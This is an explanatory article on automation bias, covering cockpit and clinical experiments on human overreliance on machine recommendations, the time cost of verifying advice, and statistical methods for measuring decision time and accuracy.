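# Automation bias in recommender systems: why checking AI recommendations can slow human decisions

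## Automation bias and the cost of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can arise wherever software proposes a choice and a person has the final word, such as when a hospital system suggests a dose, a coding assistant offers the next line of a program, or an online shop puts one kettle at the top of the list. A recommendation here is any machine output that proposes a choice a person may accept or reject, including alerts and draft letters. Organisations usually install recommender systems hoping for better and quicker decisions. But people catch the machine's mistakes only by checking for them, which sometimes takes more time than the recommendation saved.

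How a recommendation can be checked depends largely on whether the question has a right answer. Decision-support systems advise on questions that do, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, and somebody can usually establish later whether the advice was wrong. Preference recommenders, which film services and online shops run, suggest things a person may like, and only the person who watched the film or bought the product can judge whether the suggestion was good.

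Research on automation bias developed around decision support, and the concept fits best there. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that the bias requires available evidence that contradicts the machine. On their account, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows the bias only when such evidence is available, such as clearly conflicting readings on the flight instruments. A shopper who buys the top-ranked kettle without comparing any others skips a check in much the same way, but the resulting errors are far harder to count because nobody else can judge the purchase wrong.

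### The cockpit experiments

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor prescribes an excessive dose that the software proposed. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. Both terms come from aviation, where the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automated cockpits through the 1990s. In *Automation Bias* (1998), they and their colleagues traced both errors to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this account, the person takes a mental shortcut and stops looking for evidence because the machine appears to have checked already.

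Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early study of a simulated engine fire, in which Mosier's team gave some pilots an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist. In later trials, pilots on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco saw a false engine-fire message. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

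Results like these leave doubt about whether automation causes omission errors. A pilot who overlooks a fault that the system didn't announce might have overlooked it without automation too. Testing this requires an unaided condition, in which people decide the same cases without a recommendation. Skitka describes an experiment with such a condition in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on work with Mosier.

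Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and 100 events across the eight flights required a button press. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were. The aid handled 88 events correctly, stayed silent on six, and gave a directive that the instruments contradicted on the other six.

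The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, about 41%, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, about 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but the group's own average works out to about 59%.) The unaided group's near-perfect record is partly due to the scoring, which counted an event as missed only if the student pressed nothing. On the 88 ordinary events, where only the correct press counted, unaided students got about 72 right. Even so, the gap on the unannounced events is far too wide for ordinary inattention to explain.

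Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for students without it. In the abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) report that the students without the aid performed better, which is true for the events on which the aid failed. A student who followed the aid every time would have scored 88. The aided students responded correctly to between five and six of its twelve failures but got about five of the events it had got right wrong, so their checking added less than one correct response per 100 events.

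The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its notices and directives were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Exaggerated faith in computers therefore seems not to explain their behavior. They still followed the aid against instruments that they knew to be accurate. This is overreliance, which means accepting recommendations more often than their accuracy warrants. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had left the checking to the aid without believing it was infallible.

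Telling people to check was a weak remedy. In a second experiment, Skitka recruited 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. During training, one group was told that they could verify the aid's directives, and another that they must. A third group was also told that they must verify, and was taught about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member affected either type of error. Students told only that they must verify followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong directives, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 followed by those told that they could. Explaining the bias lowered the average to 2.59, still over 40% of the wrong directives, and had no effect on omission errors.

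Professional pilots' own sense of accountability seems to affect how much they check automation more than accountability imposed by others. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable did not have that effect. Because the feeling was not randomly assigned, the pilots who had it may simply have been more careful already.

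### From cockpits to clinics

The best-known single estimate of the harm done by wrong recommendations comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) systematically reviewed the literature and pooled four healthcare studies that compared people given wrong computer advice with people given none. In three of the studies, people read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The fourth tested whether nurses spotted errors in drug orders for children and compared computer-generated orders with handwritten ones.

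People made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases (54%) when given wrong advice, and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it. After weighting the studies, Goddard calculated a risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), meaning that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, equal to about twelve percentage points in these data. It applies only to cases in which the machine was wrong, so a hospital cannot use it to judge whether a system does harm overall. Because the estimate comes from four small studies, three of them on the same task, it is a rough guide to other kinds of work, and Goddard herself called the analysis indicative.

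The 42% is an imperfect measure of automation bias because many clinicians also reached the wrong answer without a computer's advice. A wrong decision after wrong advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice misled any one person. A better method is to ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice, and count the switches from right to wrong. In the four studies Goddard found with this design, 6% to 11% of cases switched from right to wrong. Switches from wrong to right were often more common, so a system can cause automation bias and still be worth having. In one of the studies, 12% of cases went from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong.

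### What goes wrong in the check

Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated process because it seems to be running well. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey associate complacency with multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied them separately.

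The overlap is clearest in people who accept advice without verifying it against other evidence. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system while an aid diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants accepted it in one experiment and 75% in another. Most of the participants who accepted it had not checked every reading needed to test it. Among those who had, only a minority made the error.

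That minority matters because more checking alone may not solve the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence, and strong when a person is aware of the evidence but follows the machine anyway. Manzey and colleagues add a third possibility from their own experiments, in which people call up the contradictory reading but pay too little attention to take it in. Still, the evidence from these experiments is that most commission errors begin with a skipped or incomplete check.

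### Why resisting the bias takes longer

Skipping the check is appealing largely because it is quick. In the life-support simulation, the operator must click on a hidden reading to see it, and it then appears for ten seconds. Testing most of the aid's diagnoses takes two to four readings, and for the most complex faults the operator must also intervene in the system and see what happens. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. The time and mental effort that checking takes are its verification cost, which a person avoids by accepting the diagnosis on sight.

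In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist has to set an antibiotic dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Without software, she takes four minutes to open the record, find the latest kidney result, look up the dosing rule and calculate the dose. The hospital then installs software that proposes a dose. If she reads the proposal and accepts it, she finishes in half a minute. If she checks it, she spends half a minute reading it, four minutes working out the dose as before, and another half minute comparing the two answers. Her decision time, measured from when the case appears to when she records her final choice, is then five minutes, one minute longer than without the software.

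Over twenty patients, the pharmacist would spend 80 minutes working alone, 10 minutes accepting every recommendation, or 100 minutes checking every one. If the software gets one dose in twenty wrong, accepting everything saves her 70 minutes compared with working alone, but one patient goes home with the wrong dose. This is an escaped error, a machine error that the person doesn't catch and that goes into use. A manager who looked only at speed would rate her the software's best user and might retrain a colleague who checks every dose.

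Automation bias makes people decide faster because they check the software's recommendations too little. Checking takes time, so a reviewer who slows down after the software arrives may be using it properly. She may also be confused by the screen or rereading the same line, and her decision time alone can't show which. This is an instance of the speed-accuracy trade-off: people can usually decide faster by accepting more errors, so decision time and error rate have to be interpreted together. The worst outcome occurs when strong automation bias leads someone to disregard their own check. A pharmacist who spends the full five minutes checking, reaches a different answer, and still defers to the software's wrong recommendation has lost the time without avoiding the error.

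The pharmacist lost a minute because her check repeated the whole decision. If the software displayed the kidney result and the dosing rule next to the proposed dose, she might need only one minute to confirm that they fit together, and the case would take her a minute and a half instead of four. The difficulty of checking a recommendation, which researchers call verification complexity, varies greatly between tasks. How many recommendations deserve a full check depends on how often the machine errs and how serious its errors are. On any task, a person who checks a recommendation saves time only if reading and verifying it together take less time than making the decision alone.

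## Where the extra time comes from

Whether a recommendation saves time depends on which parts of the work it replaces. The pharmacist's full check includes every step of the original decision, plus reading the proposal and comparing it with her own answer. If the two differ, she also has to find out which is wrong.

| Step | Deciding alone | Accepting on sight | Checking by redoing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
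| Read the case | Yes | Briefly, if at all | Yes |
| Read the recommendation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Look for evidence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Form one's own view | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compare the two | No | No | Yes |
| Settle a disagreement | No | No | If the two differ |

The order of the steps varies, and some checks are shorter than the one in the last column. For example, a person who reads the recommendation first can simply look for evidence that would rule it out, and may never need to work out her own answer.

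*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this kind of work mathematically. In the model, verification adds effort only once a person has handed the task to the machine. A light check catches the obvious errors. A deeper one means redoing the calculation independently, consulting outside sources or asking an expert, and each further step takes more effort. A worker who finds an error then has to do the whole task herself, on top of the checking she has already done.

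When the pharmacist who checks by redoing the work finds a mismatch, she has already calculated a dose but doesn't yet know whether hers or the software's is right. If going back through the record to find out takes her three minutes, the case takes eight minutes in total, twice as long as it would have taken her alone. Mismatches also occur when the software is right and she has made a slip, so their number depends on her error rate as well as the software's.

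### Asking for advice and reading it

Research on fighter cockpits revealed these costs in the 1980s and early 1990s, when engineers hoped that expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, would advise pilots in combat. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) describes a 1986 experiment by Aretz and colleagues in which people on a simulated mission had to request the system's advice. Making the request was demanding enough to lower their overall performance. When the same advice appeared automatically, they did better than people who had no advice. The experiment shows that having to ask for useful advice can hurt a busy person's performance more than the advice helps, but it measured success on the mission, not how many seconds a request took.

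Reading and interpreting advice takes time. Endsley and Kiris describe a 1990 experiment by Selcon, who displayed the probability that the system assigned to each option. The probabilities sped up decisions only when they were clearly different. When they were close together, people took longer than they did with no probabilities. If the probabilities are 63%, 25% and 12%, one option is clearly favored, but if they are 36%, 33% and 31%, the reader has three more numbers to weigh and still no clear choice.

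Endsley and Kiris followed this up by testing several ways of displaying a system's confidence. They recruited 45 Air Force pilots, who averaged about 2,100 flying hours, and 45 students who had never flown. Each person made ten decisions about simulated air combat, such as which targets to attack, and six about driving, such as which route to take when short of fuel and time. Every decision had three options. Depending on their group, people saw the system's confidence in each option as a percentage, a bar, a rank from one to three, or a label of high, medium or low. A control group saw only the options.

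The group with labels was the fastest, averaging 10.0 seconds per decision, followed by the groups with ranks (12.3 seconds), no confidence information (12.9), bars (14.0) and percentages (14.7). The 1.8-second difference between percentages and no confidence information was statistically significant in the aircraft task, but not in the driving task or across both tasks combined. The labels' advantage over no confidence information was significant in the driving task but not in the aircraft task.

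Even the significant differences are less certain than they appear, because the analysis treated about 1,400 decisions as independent when they came from only 90 people, 18 per display type. A few slow readers in one group could have shifted its average considerably.

The control group also had the system's list of three options and didn't have to think of any, so the experiment can't show how much time the list saved. It can show the effect of adding confidence information to the list. People who saw that information picked the best option no more often than those who didn't, and felt no surer of their decisions. The students chose something other than the best option in 42% of the aircraft decisions, but even there they made no apparent use of the system's probabilities. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people were combining the displayed confidence with their own reasoning, which lengthened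 the decision in some formats and shortened it in others.

The labels may have been faster because a word is easier to take in than a percentage. But showing high confidence can also save time by discouraging people from checking. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people examined less information when the machine displayed high confidence in its diagnosis, and they were more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

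### Judging the case and then the machine

The extra time people spend comparing two answers is easiest to isolate in a task with nothing to look up. Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, asked 47 students to act as factory inspectors, accepting short bars on a screen and rejecting long ones. They dropped three students whose accuracy was below 70%, which left 44. On hard trials the lengths varied more, which made short and long bars more difficult to tell apart.

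Each student worked alone in some trials and with an automated aid in others. The aid was right either 95% or 80% of the time. In one format, the students saw the aid's answer and then chose "short" or "long" themselves, as they did when working alone. In the other, they had to agree or disagree with the aid. The table gives the median response time in milliseconds and the mean accuracy in each condition.

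| Condition | Easy: time | Easy: accuracy | Hard: time | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 639 | 84.8% | 652 | 75.8% |
| 95% aid, choose directly | 669 | 91.4% | 693 | 86.5% |
| 95% aid, agree or disagree | 657 | 93.0% | 657 | 89.3% |
| 80% aid, choose directly | 657 | 85.3% | 692 | 78.7% |
| 80% aid, agree or disagree | 811 | 82.7% | 834 | 77.5% |

No version of the aid made the typical response faster than working alone. Most of the differences are small, with confidence intervals that overlap those for unaided work. The clear exception is agreeing or disagreeing with the worse aid, which took 811 milliseconds on easy trials, 27% longer than the 639 milliseconds without an aid. Accuracy on those trials was also slightly lower than without the aid, but the difference could be due to chance.

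Mahoney and Houpt had predicted this slowdown. To agree or disagree with an aid they don't trust, people must make two decisions in a row: they judge the bar for themselves, then compare their answer with the aid's. Choosing "short" or "long" takes only one decision, and people can treat the aid's answer as a hint or ignore it. The worse aid was equally accurate in both formats, yet on easy trials the students took 154 milliseconds longer to agree or disagree with it than to choose directly.

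With the better aid, the extra decision appeared to add almost no time, with a median response time of 657 milliseconds against 639 without an aid. But students responded in two ways, and the median describes neither well. Some agreed almost immediately, whatever the aid had answered, while others judged the bar before answering and took about as long as they did when choosing directly. A graph of all the response times therefore has two humps. No such split was visible with the worse aid, although Mahoney and Houpt left open whether closer analysis would find one.

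More frequent disagreement probably explains only a small part of the difference between the two aids. If the students' errors were unrelated to the aid's, a student who judged every easy bar independently would disagree with the better aid about 19% of the time and with the worse one about 29%. Ten more disagreements in every hundred trials are unlikely to raise the median by 154 milliseconds. More likely, fewer students felt able to skip their own judgement when the aid was often wrong. Mahoney and Houpt's model of the response times is consistent with this, since it suggests that students were more cautious when agreeing or disagreeing with the worse aid.

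That caution gained the students very little. On easy trials they would have been slightly more accurate, and much faster, working alone. On hard trials they scored 77.5%, when always agreeing with the aid would have given them about 80%. With the better aid they averaged 89.3% on hard trials, again less than they would have scored by always agreeing (the paper gives that aid's accuracy as 95% in its method section and 92% in its discussion). Checking helps only when people can tell which of the aid's answers are wrong, and on the hard trials these students often couldn't.

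The task is very different from pharmacy work. Comparing two answers takes a fraction of a second, which is trivial next to a four-minute calculation. But the pharmacist also duplicates the judgement, and that takes the full four minutes.

### When the two answers differ

If people commit to an answer before they see any advice, an experimenter can separately time what they do afterwards. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants set a slider to state a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then move the slider. Some already held an extreme belief that the recommendation confirmed, and left the slider where it was. They still spent a median of two seconds, and an average of three, on the second decision. Since they kept their answer, they spent that time receiving the advice and carrying on.

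An AI recommendation adds considerably more time when it contradicts the person's own choice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and chose again. The second choice took only 54% as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people made a diagnosis with the help of an AI voice. Their final decision took an average of 2.7 seconds after the AI confirmed their first diagnosis and 6.0 seconds after it contradicted them. In a statistical model of the same data, decisions took 1.82 times as long after a disagreement (95% confidence interval 1.64 to 2.02), almost the same ratio as in the 2025 study.

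The extra time also tends to fall on cases that were already slow. In the 2025 experiment, each doubling of the time people spent on their first choice went with a 26% increase in the time they spent on the second. People probably take longer to consider advice when they were unsure of their own answer. An organisation that tests a system on easy cases may therefore underestimate how long its staff will spend on hard ones.

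Experienced professionals may lose less time to bad advice. *World of ScoreCraft* (2025) timed sleep technologists, who label each short stretch of a patient's overnight recording with a stage of sleep. When a recommendation was wrong, they took only 0.3 seconds longer on traditional recordings and 0.1 seconds longer on recordings from equipment that patients had fitted themselves. Such a small delay could mean either that experts recognise a bad recommendation at a glance or that they accept it without noticing the error.

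The life-support simulation described earlier helps separate these two possibilities. Manzey and colleagues recorded how long participants spent on each reading they opened. Those who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent much longer per reading than they had on earlier faults, which the aid had diagnosed correctly. Those who missed it spent their usual time on each reading. Much of the delay in that experiment therefore came from people who had noticed the conflict and were trying to resolve it.

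### Mental effort as a separate cost

Participants who kept to their usual pace had often spent the time a check requires without paying attention to it. Across Manzey and colleagues' two experiments, 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong, so skipped readings account for fewer than half of these errors. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation at this point and asked people what they had seen. Of the five who had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid, four could not report them correctly. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the display had shown a much lower flow.

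Checking a recommendation takes time and mental effort, which can vary independently. A pharmacist who orders a repeat blood test may wait hours for the result with hardly any mental effort. Working out how three drugs interact might take her only two minutes, but by the twentieth patient she may be too tired to do it carefully. Measuring decision time would account for the wait but not for most of the fatigue.

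Effort may also explain why people skip checks when they have nothing else to do. Many researchers had believed that automation bias occurs only when people juggle several tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* places complacency in the same setting. To test this belief, Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, searched for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation. They included only studies whose participants could do the task by hand and verify whether the automation was correct. Of 890 papers, 40 met the criteria, six of them from health care.

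Lyell and Coiera rated each task's verification complexity and found automation bias in people who had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and the automation's output was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the common factor is cognitive load, the demand a task places on a person's limited capacity to hold and process information. Both a second task and a complicated check use up some of that capacity. On this account, a doctor in a quiet office could be as prone to the bias as a pilot watching several displays, if the diagnosis is hard enough to verify.

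The review can't establish that complexity causes the bias, because the 40 studies differed in many other ways and reported automation bias inconsistently. Few tested statistically whether the bias exceeded the errors of a control group. Manzey and colleagues offer a more direct test, because the same people faced faults of varying complexity. They opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a check required only two, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when it also required an intervention.

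The overall decline was modest, but on the most complex faults, people whose aid would carry out the whole repair completed fewer of the necessary checking steps than the other groups. Most of them still opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions, the most laborious part of the check. All the participants also had side tasks, so these results can't show how they would have behaved with a single task.

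### When the same recommendation saves time

The aids in the life-support simulation saved time despite these checks. People who received a diagnosis opened an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, yet they identified faults considerably faster than people working by hand and reported a lower workload. Identification took about 28 seconds with the two aids that left the repair to the operator, and 21 seconds with the one that also carried out the repair.

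The likely reason is that operators working alone had to find out which of nine possible malfunctions had occurred, while those given a diagnosis could go straight to the two to four readings that would test it. Over time, participants also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, so their checks became shorter without becoming less complete.

Part of the aid's advantage came from how the experiment worked. The clock ran until the operator ordered the correct repair. People without an aid chose the wrong repair first for about 9% of faults, so they also lost time recovering from their mistakes. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly except the last, so there were few disagreements to settle. On that last fault, 18 of the 42 people using the aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 people working by hand got the fault wrong.

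The pharmacist has no such search to skip, so a recommendation that she checks saves her time only when the evidence comes with it, such as when the software shows the kidney result and the dosing rule. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the time AI saves, supports the general view that an assistant's usefulness depends more on how easily its output can be checked than on how accurate it is.

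The length of a recommendation is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. As *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes of scientific research, a brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. A doctor may have to search a patient's record to confirm a proposed dose, which is a single number, but may need only one careful reading to check a two-page letter to a patient they saw that morning.

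Supplying evidence saves time only if the person would otherwise have had to find it or work it out. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) compared a system that recommended an answer with a hypothesis-driven system, which helps people weigh the evidence for possible answers without telling them which to choose. People took an average of 28.9 seconds with the recommendation and 48.5 with the hypothesis-driven system, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. However, the recommendation biased people in a less visible way, making them more inclined to give a positive answer than a control group was. The hypothesis-driven system had no significant effect of this kind. The kidney result is worth showing to the pharmacist because she would have looked it up anyway, but a page of general background on the antibiotic would only give her more to read.

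## Measuring decision time

Showing the kidney result next to the proposed dose should save pharmacists time, but a hospital must time them to confirm this. Two analysts could time the same pharmacists and reach opposite conclusions, depending on when they stop timing and how they average the times.

### Setting the clock

Decision time runs from when the case appears to when the final choice is made, so it includes any wait for the recommendation. If the software takes 20 seconds to propose a dose and the pharmacist waits for it, those 20 seconds are part of the time it takes to decide with the software. The software should log when she leaves the screen, because otherwise a phone call could be mistaken for a long check.

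Measured decision time can leave out the time spent later on fixing errors. *Counting the Bandages* illustrates this with two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster, but somebody else has to find and fix the two wrong figures.

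A study should therefore follow each case until the result is in use, and record the time spent on later corrections, whoever makes them. It is best to report this time separately from decision time, because corrections may come weeks later and some errors are never found. *Counting the Bandages* recommends counting unreported errors through an independent audit of the finished work from both conditions, with auditors who don't know which condition each piece of work came from.

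### Comparing similar cases

The hospital also needs times for similar cases without the recommendation, and it should assign cases to the two conditions at random. If pharmacists decide when to use the software, they may use it mostly for easy cases, which would make it look faster than it is. Randomly assigning cases also lets the hospital compare each pharmacist's times with and without the software. However, seeing the software's doses may change how a pharmacist works on later cases without them. Randomly assigning each pharmacist to one condition avoids this problem, but it takes more pharmacists to get an equally precise answer.

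In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested the same people with and without automated advice in a simulated air traffic task. The 24 participants judged whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. On each of two days, they made one block of 600 decisions alone and another block of 600 with an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the order of the blocks varied. The researchers matched the aircraft's speeds and distances across the blocks, but changed the call signs and flight directions so that people wouldn't recognise a pair. In the unaided block, a meaningless row of symbols filled the space where the advice appeared in the other block.

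The design mattered because people sped up with practice. Unaided responses averaged 2.22 seconds on the first day and 1.82 on the second, while aided responses averaged 2.61 and 1.95. Aided responses were slower on average on both days, although the second day's difference was too small to meet the study's strict test of significance. If everyone had worked alone on the first day and with the aid on the second, the averages would have been 2.22 and 1.95, and the aid would have seemed to save about a quarter of a second.

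Participants' incentives also affect how far the decision times apply elsewhere. Participants lost nine times as much of their bonus for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice, so they had good reason to check. Staff whose manager rewards speed would probably respond faster and catch fewer errors.

Thousands of decisions can't make up for having few people, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. *Counting the Bandages* reports simulations of a study in which 16 people did 15 tasks each and the aid helped some people more than others. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect in 95% of such studies. Intervals that treated the tasks as independent contained it in only 88%, while intervals based on recalculating the effect with each person left out in turn contained it in 95%.

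### Recording accuracy with every time

The analyst should record accuracy alongside every decision time and separate cases where the recommendation was right from cases where it was wrong. These two kinds of case looked very different in the air traffic experiment. The times below are averages for correct decisions only.

| Advice | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy alone, matched cases | Time with aid | Time alone, matched cases |
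|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Right advice improved accuracy without making people noticeably faster. Wrong advice made them less accurate, and those who resisted it took almost half a second longer. Since only one recommendation in ten was wrong, the aid raised overall accuracy from 89% to about 92% and added roughly a tenth of a second to the average correct decision. The daily averages exaggerate the delay because they appear to give right and wrong advice equal weight. They also leave out the times of people who followed wrong advice, which an organisation would need to plan its staffing.

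Overall accuracy can hide how people use advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) breaks it into parts with a formula, which assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's:

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)(1 − *f*) + (1 − *h*)*mt*

Here *h* is the chance that the person would be right alone, and *m* is the chance that the machine is right. When only the machine is right, the person takes its advice with probability *t*. When only the person is right, she follows the machine's wrong advice with probability *f*.

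Suppose a pharmacist is right 80% of the time and the software 90%. If she accepts all its advice, *t* and *f* are both 1 and her accuracy is 90%. If she accepts 70% of the advice that would correct her (*t* = 0.7) and 30% of the advice that would mislead her (*f* = 0.3), her accuracy is 90.2%. The scores are nearly the same, but in the second case she is using her own judgement, and better evidence on the screen might help her judge well.

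Measuring *t* and *f* requires knowing what the person would have answered alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the machine. They separate poor results caused by following the machine too often or too rarely from those caused by following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the machine is might fix the first problem, but would do little for someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad.

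When participants have to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, they all do the unaided work first, so researchers can't tell from the total time whether the recommendation would have saved any. A study that needs to measure both unaided answers and decision time with a recommendation can ask one group to answer first and show another group the recommendation from the start.

### Choosing an average

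Decision times are skewed, with most cases fairly quick and a few very long. If nine prescriptions take three minutes each and a tenth takes forty, the mean is 6.7 minutes and the median is three. The median describes an ordinary case, but a manager who used it to plan shifts would schedule too few pharmacists.

Medians also have statistical drawbacks. *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions* explains that the median of a small sample tends to be higher than the true median. When wrong recommendations are rare, the analyst compares a small group of times with a much larger one, and *Another Warning About Median Reaction Time* notes that such unequal sample sizes can produce false differences. Correcting the bias solves that problem but often makes real differences harder to detect.

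Percentage changes add a further complication. *Counting the Bandages* gives an example in which an aid slows down short tasks and speeds up long ones. The logarithms of the unaided times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *B* is a task's unaided time, *M* the median unaided time and *A* the time with the aid, then

ln *A* = ln *B* + 0.1 − 0.3(ln *B* − ln *M*) + random variation,

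where the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.3. To see what this means in minutes, suppose the median task takes an hour and ignore the random variation. The short and long tasks in the table are one standard deviation below and above the median on the logarithmic scale.

| Task | Alone | With the aid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 22 min | 33 min | 1.49 |
| Median | 60 min | 66 min | 1.11 |
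| Long | 163 min | 134 min | 0.82 |

With the aid, the total time for the three tasks falls from 245 minutes to 233, a saving of 5%. The average of the three time ratios is 1.14, an apparent increase of 14%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the short task counts as much as the long one in the average of ratios but contributes few of the total minutes.

Over the full range of tasks, with the random variation restored, the results are even further apart:

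| Summary | Calculation | Change in time | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean ratio | exp(0.1) | +10.5% | The typical task |
| Mean of ratios | exp(0.1 + 0.09) | +20.9% | The average percentage change, counting every task equally |
| Ratio of means | exp(0.1 + 0.29 − 0.5) | −10.4% | Total hours |

The extra terms come from skew. When the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, half the variance of that logarithm determines how far the quantity's mean exceeds its median. Half the variance is 0.09 for the ratios, 0.29 for the aided times and 0.5 for the unaided times. The longer tail of the unaided times raises their mean the most, which makes the aid look good by comparison.

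The ratio of means is the right choice for staffing decisions because it compares total hours. The geometric mean ratio suits readers who want to know the aid's effect on an ordinary case, and it is what analysts estimate when they regress the logarithm of time. The mean of ratios requires timing every task both with and without the aid. In most studies people do each task only once, so researchers can't calculate this mean or identify the individual tasks on which the aid helped. Researchers should state which summary their headline figure uses.

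### Dropping very short and very long times

Researchers often discard extreme response times before averaging because very short ones may be guesses and very long ones may reflect distraction. Berger and Kiefer (2021), in *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*, tested ten ways of handling them. They simulated pairs of samples with a known difference of up to 100 milliseconds, replaced some times with outliers, and applied each method. They then compared how often a standard test found a difference in the resulting data and in the data before outliers were added.

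Keeping every decision time was the worst policy for detecting real differences, with the test finding them about 21 percentage points less often than in the clean data. Dropping times more than two standard deviations from the mean made the detection rate 3 points too high, and a limit of three standard deviations made it 5 points too low. Two rules based on medians and quartiles found differences 11 to 16 points too often, sometimes where none existed, apparently because they removed too many of the slowest times.

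But a rule that detects a difference well can still distort the estimate of its size. Miller (1991), in *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion*, showed that dropping times more than two to three standard deviations from the mean makes the average too low, because the long tail is on the slow side. This error varies with sample size, so the rule may affect the average for a small set of wrong-recommendation cases differently from the average for a large set of right ones.

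Discarding extreme times raises a more basic problem in research on automation bias, because it could remove the behavior under study. A very short time may come from someone who accepted the recommendation on sight, and a very long one from someone who checked it thoroughly. Mahoney and Houpt dropped responses made before the bar appeared and the slowest 1%, those over 4.16 seconds. The exclusion was modest, but some of the early responses could have come from students who had decided to agree with whatever the aid recommended.

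A safer approach is to set limits on decision times before seeing the data and to base them on what the person could physically have done. A pharmacist can't read a dose in a tenth of a second, but she can accept it that fast, so her response belongs in the count of unchecked cases. For long times, analysts can check the log to see whether she was working or had left the screen. They should report how many decision times they excluded from each condition and whether the result changes when those times are included.

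### Observing the check

If the evidence is on separate pages, the software can log which pages a person opened, in what order and for how long. The order matters because a patient record that the pharmacist opened after accepting the dose played no part in her decision. An analyst can also use the log to calculate the share of the decision time that she spent on evidence. This share can vary widely between decisions of the same length, since a pharmacist who takes five minutes may have the patient's record open for four minutes or for only ten seconds.

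Logs can understate or overstate how much of the evidence a person considered. The pharmacist may already know the kidney result from that morning's ward round and so have no reason to open it. Or she may open it and take nothing in, like the people in the life-support simulation who opened all the necessary readings and then misremembered them. Asking a few people right after a decision what the evidence showed can reveal when someone has taken nothing in, but it also warns them to pay attention next time.

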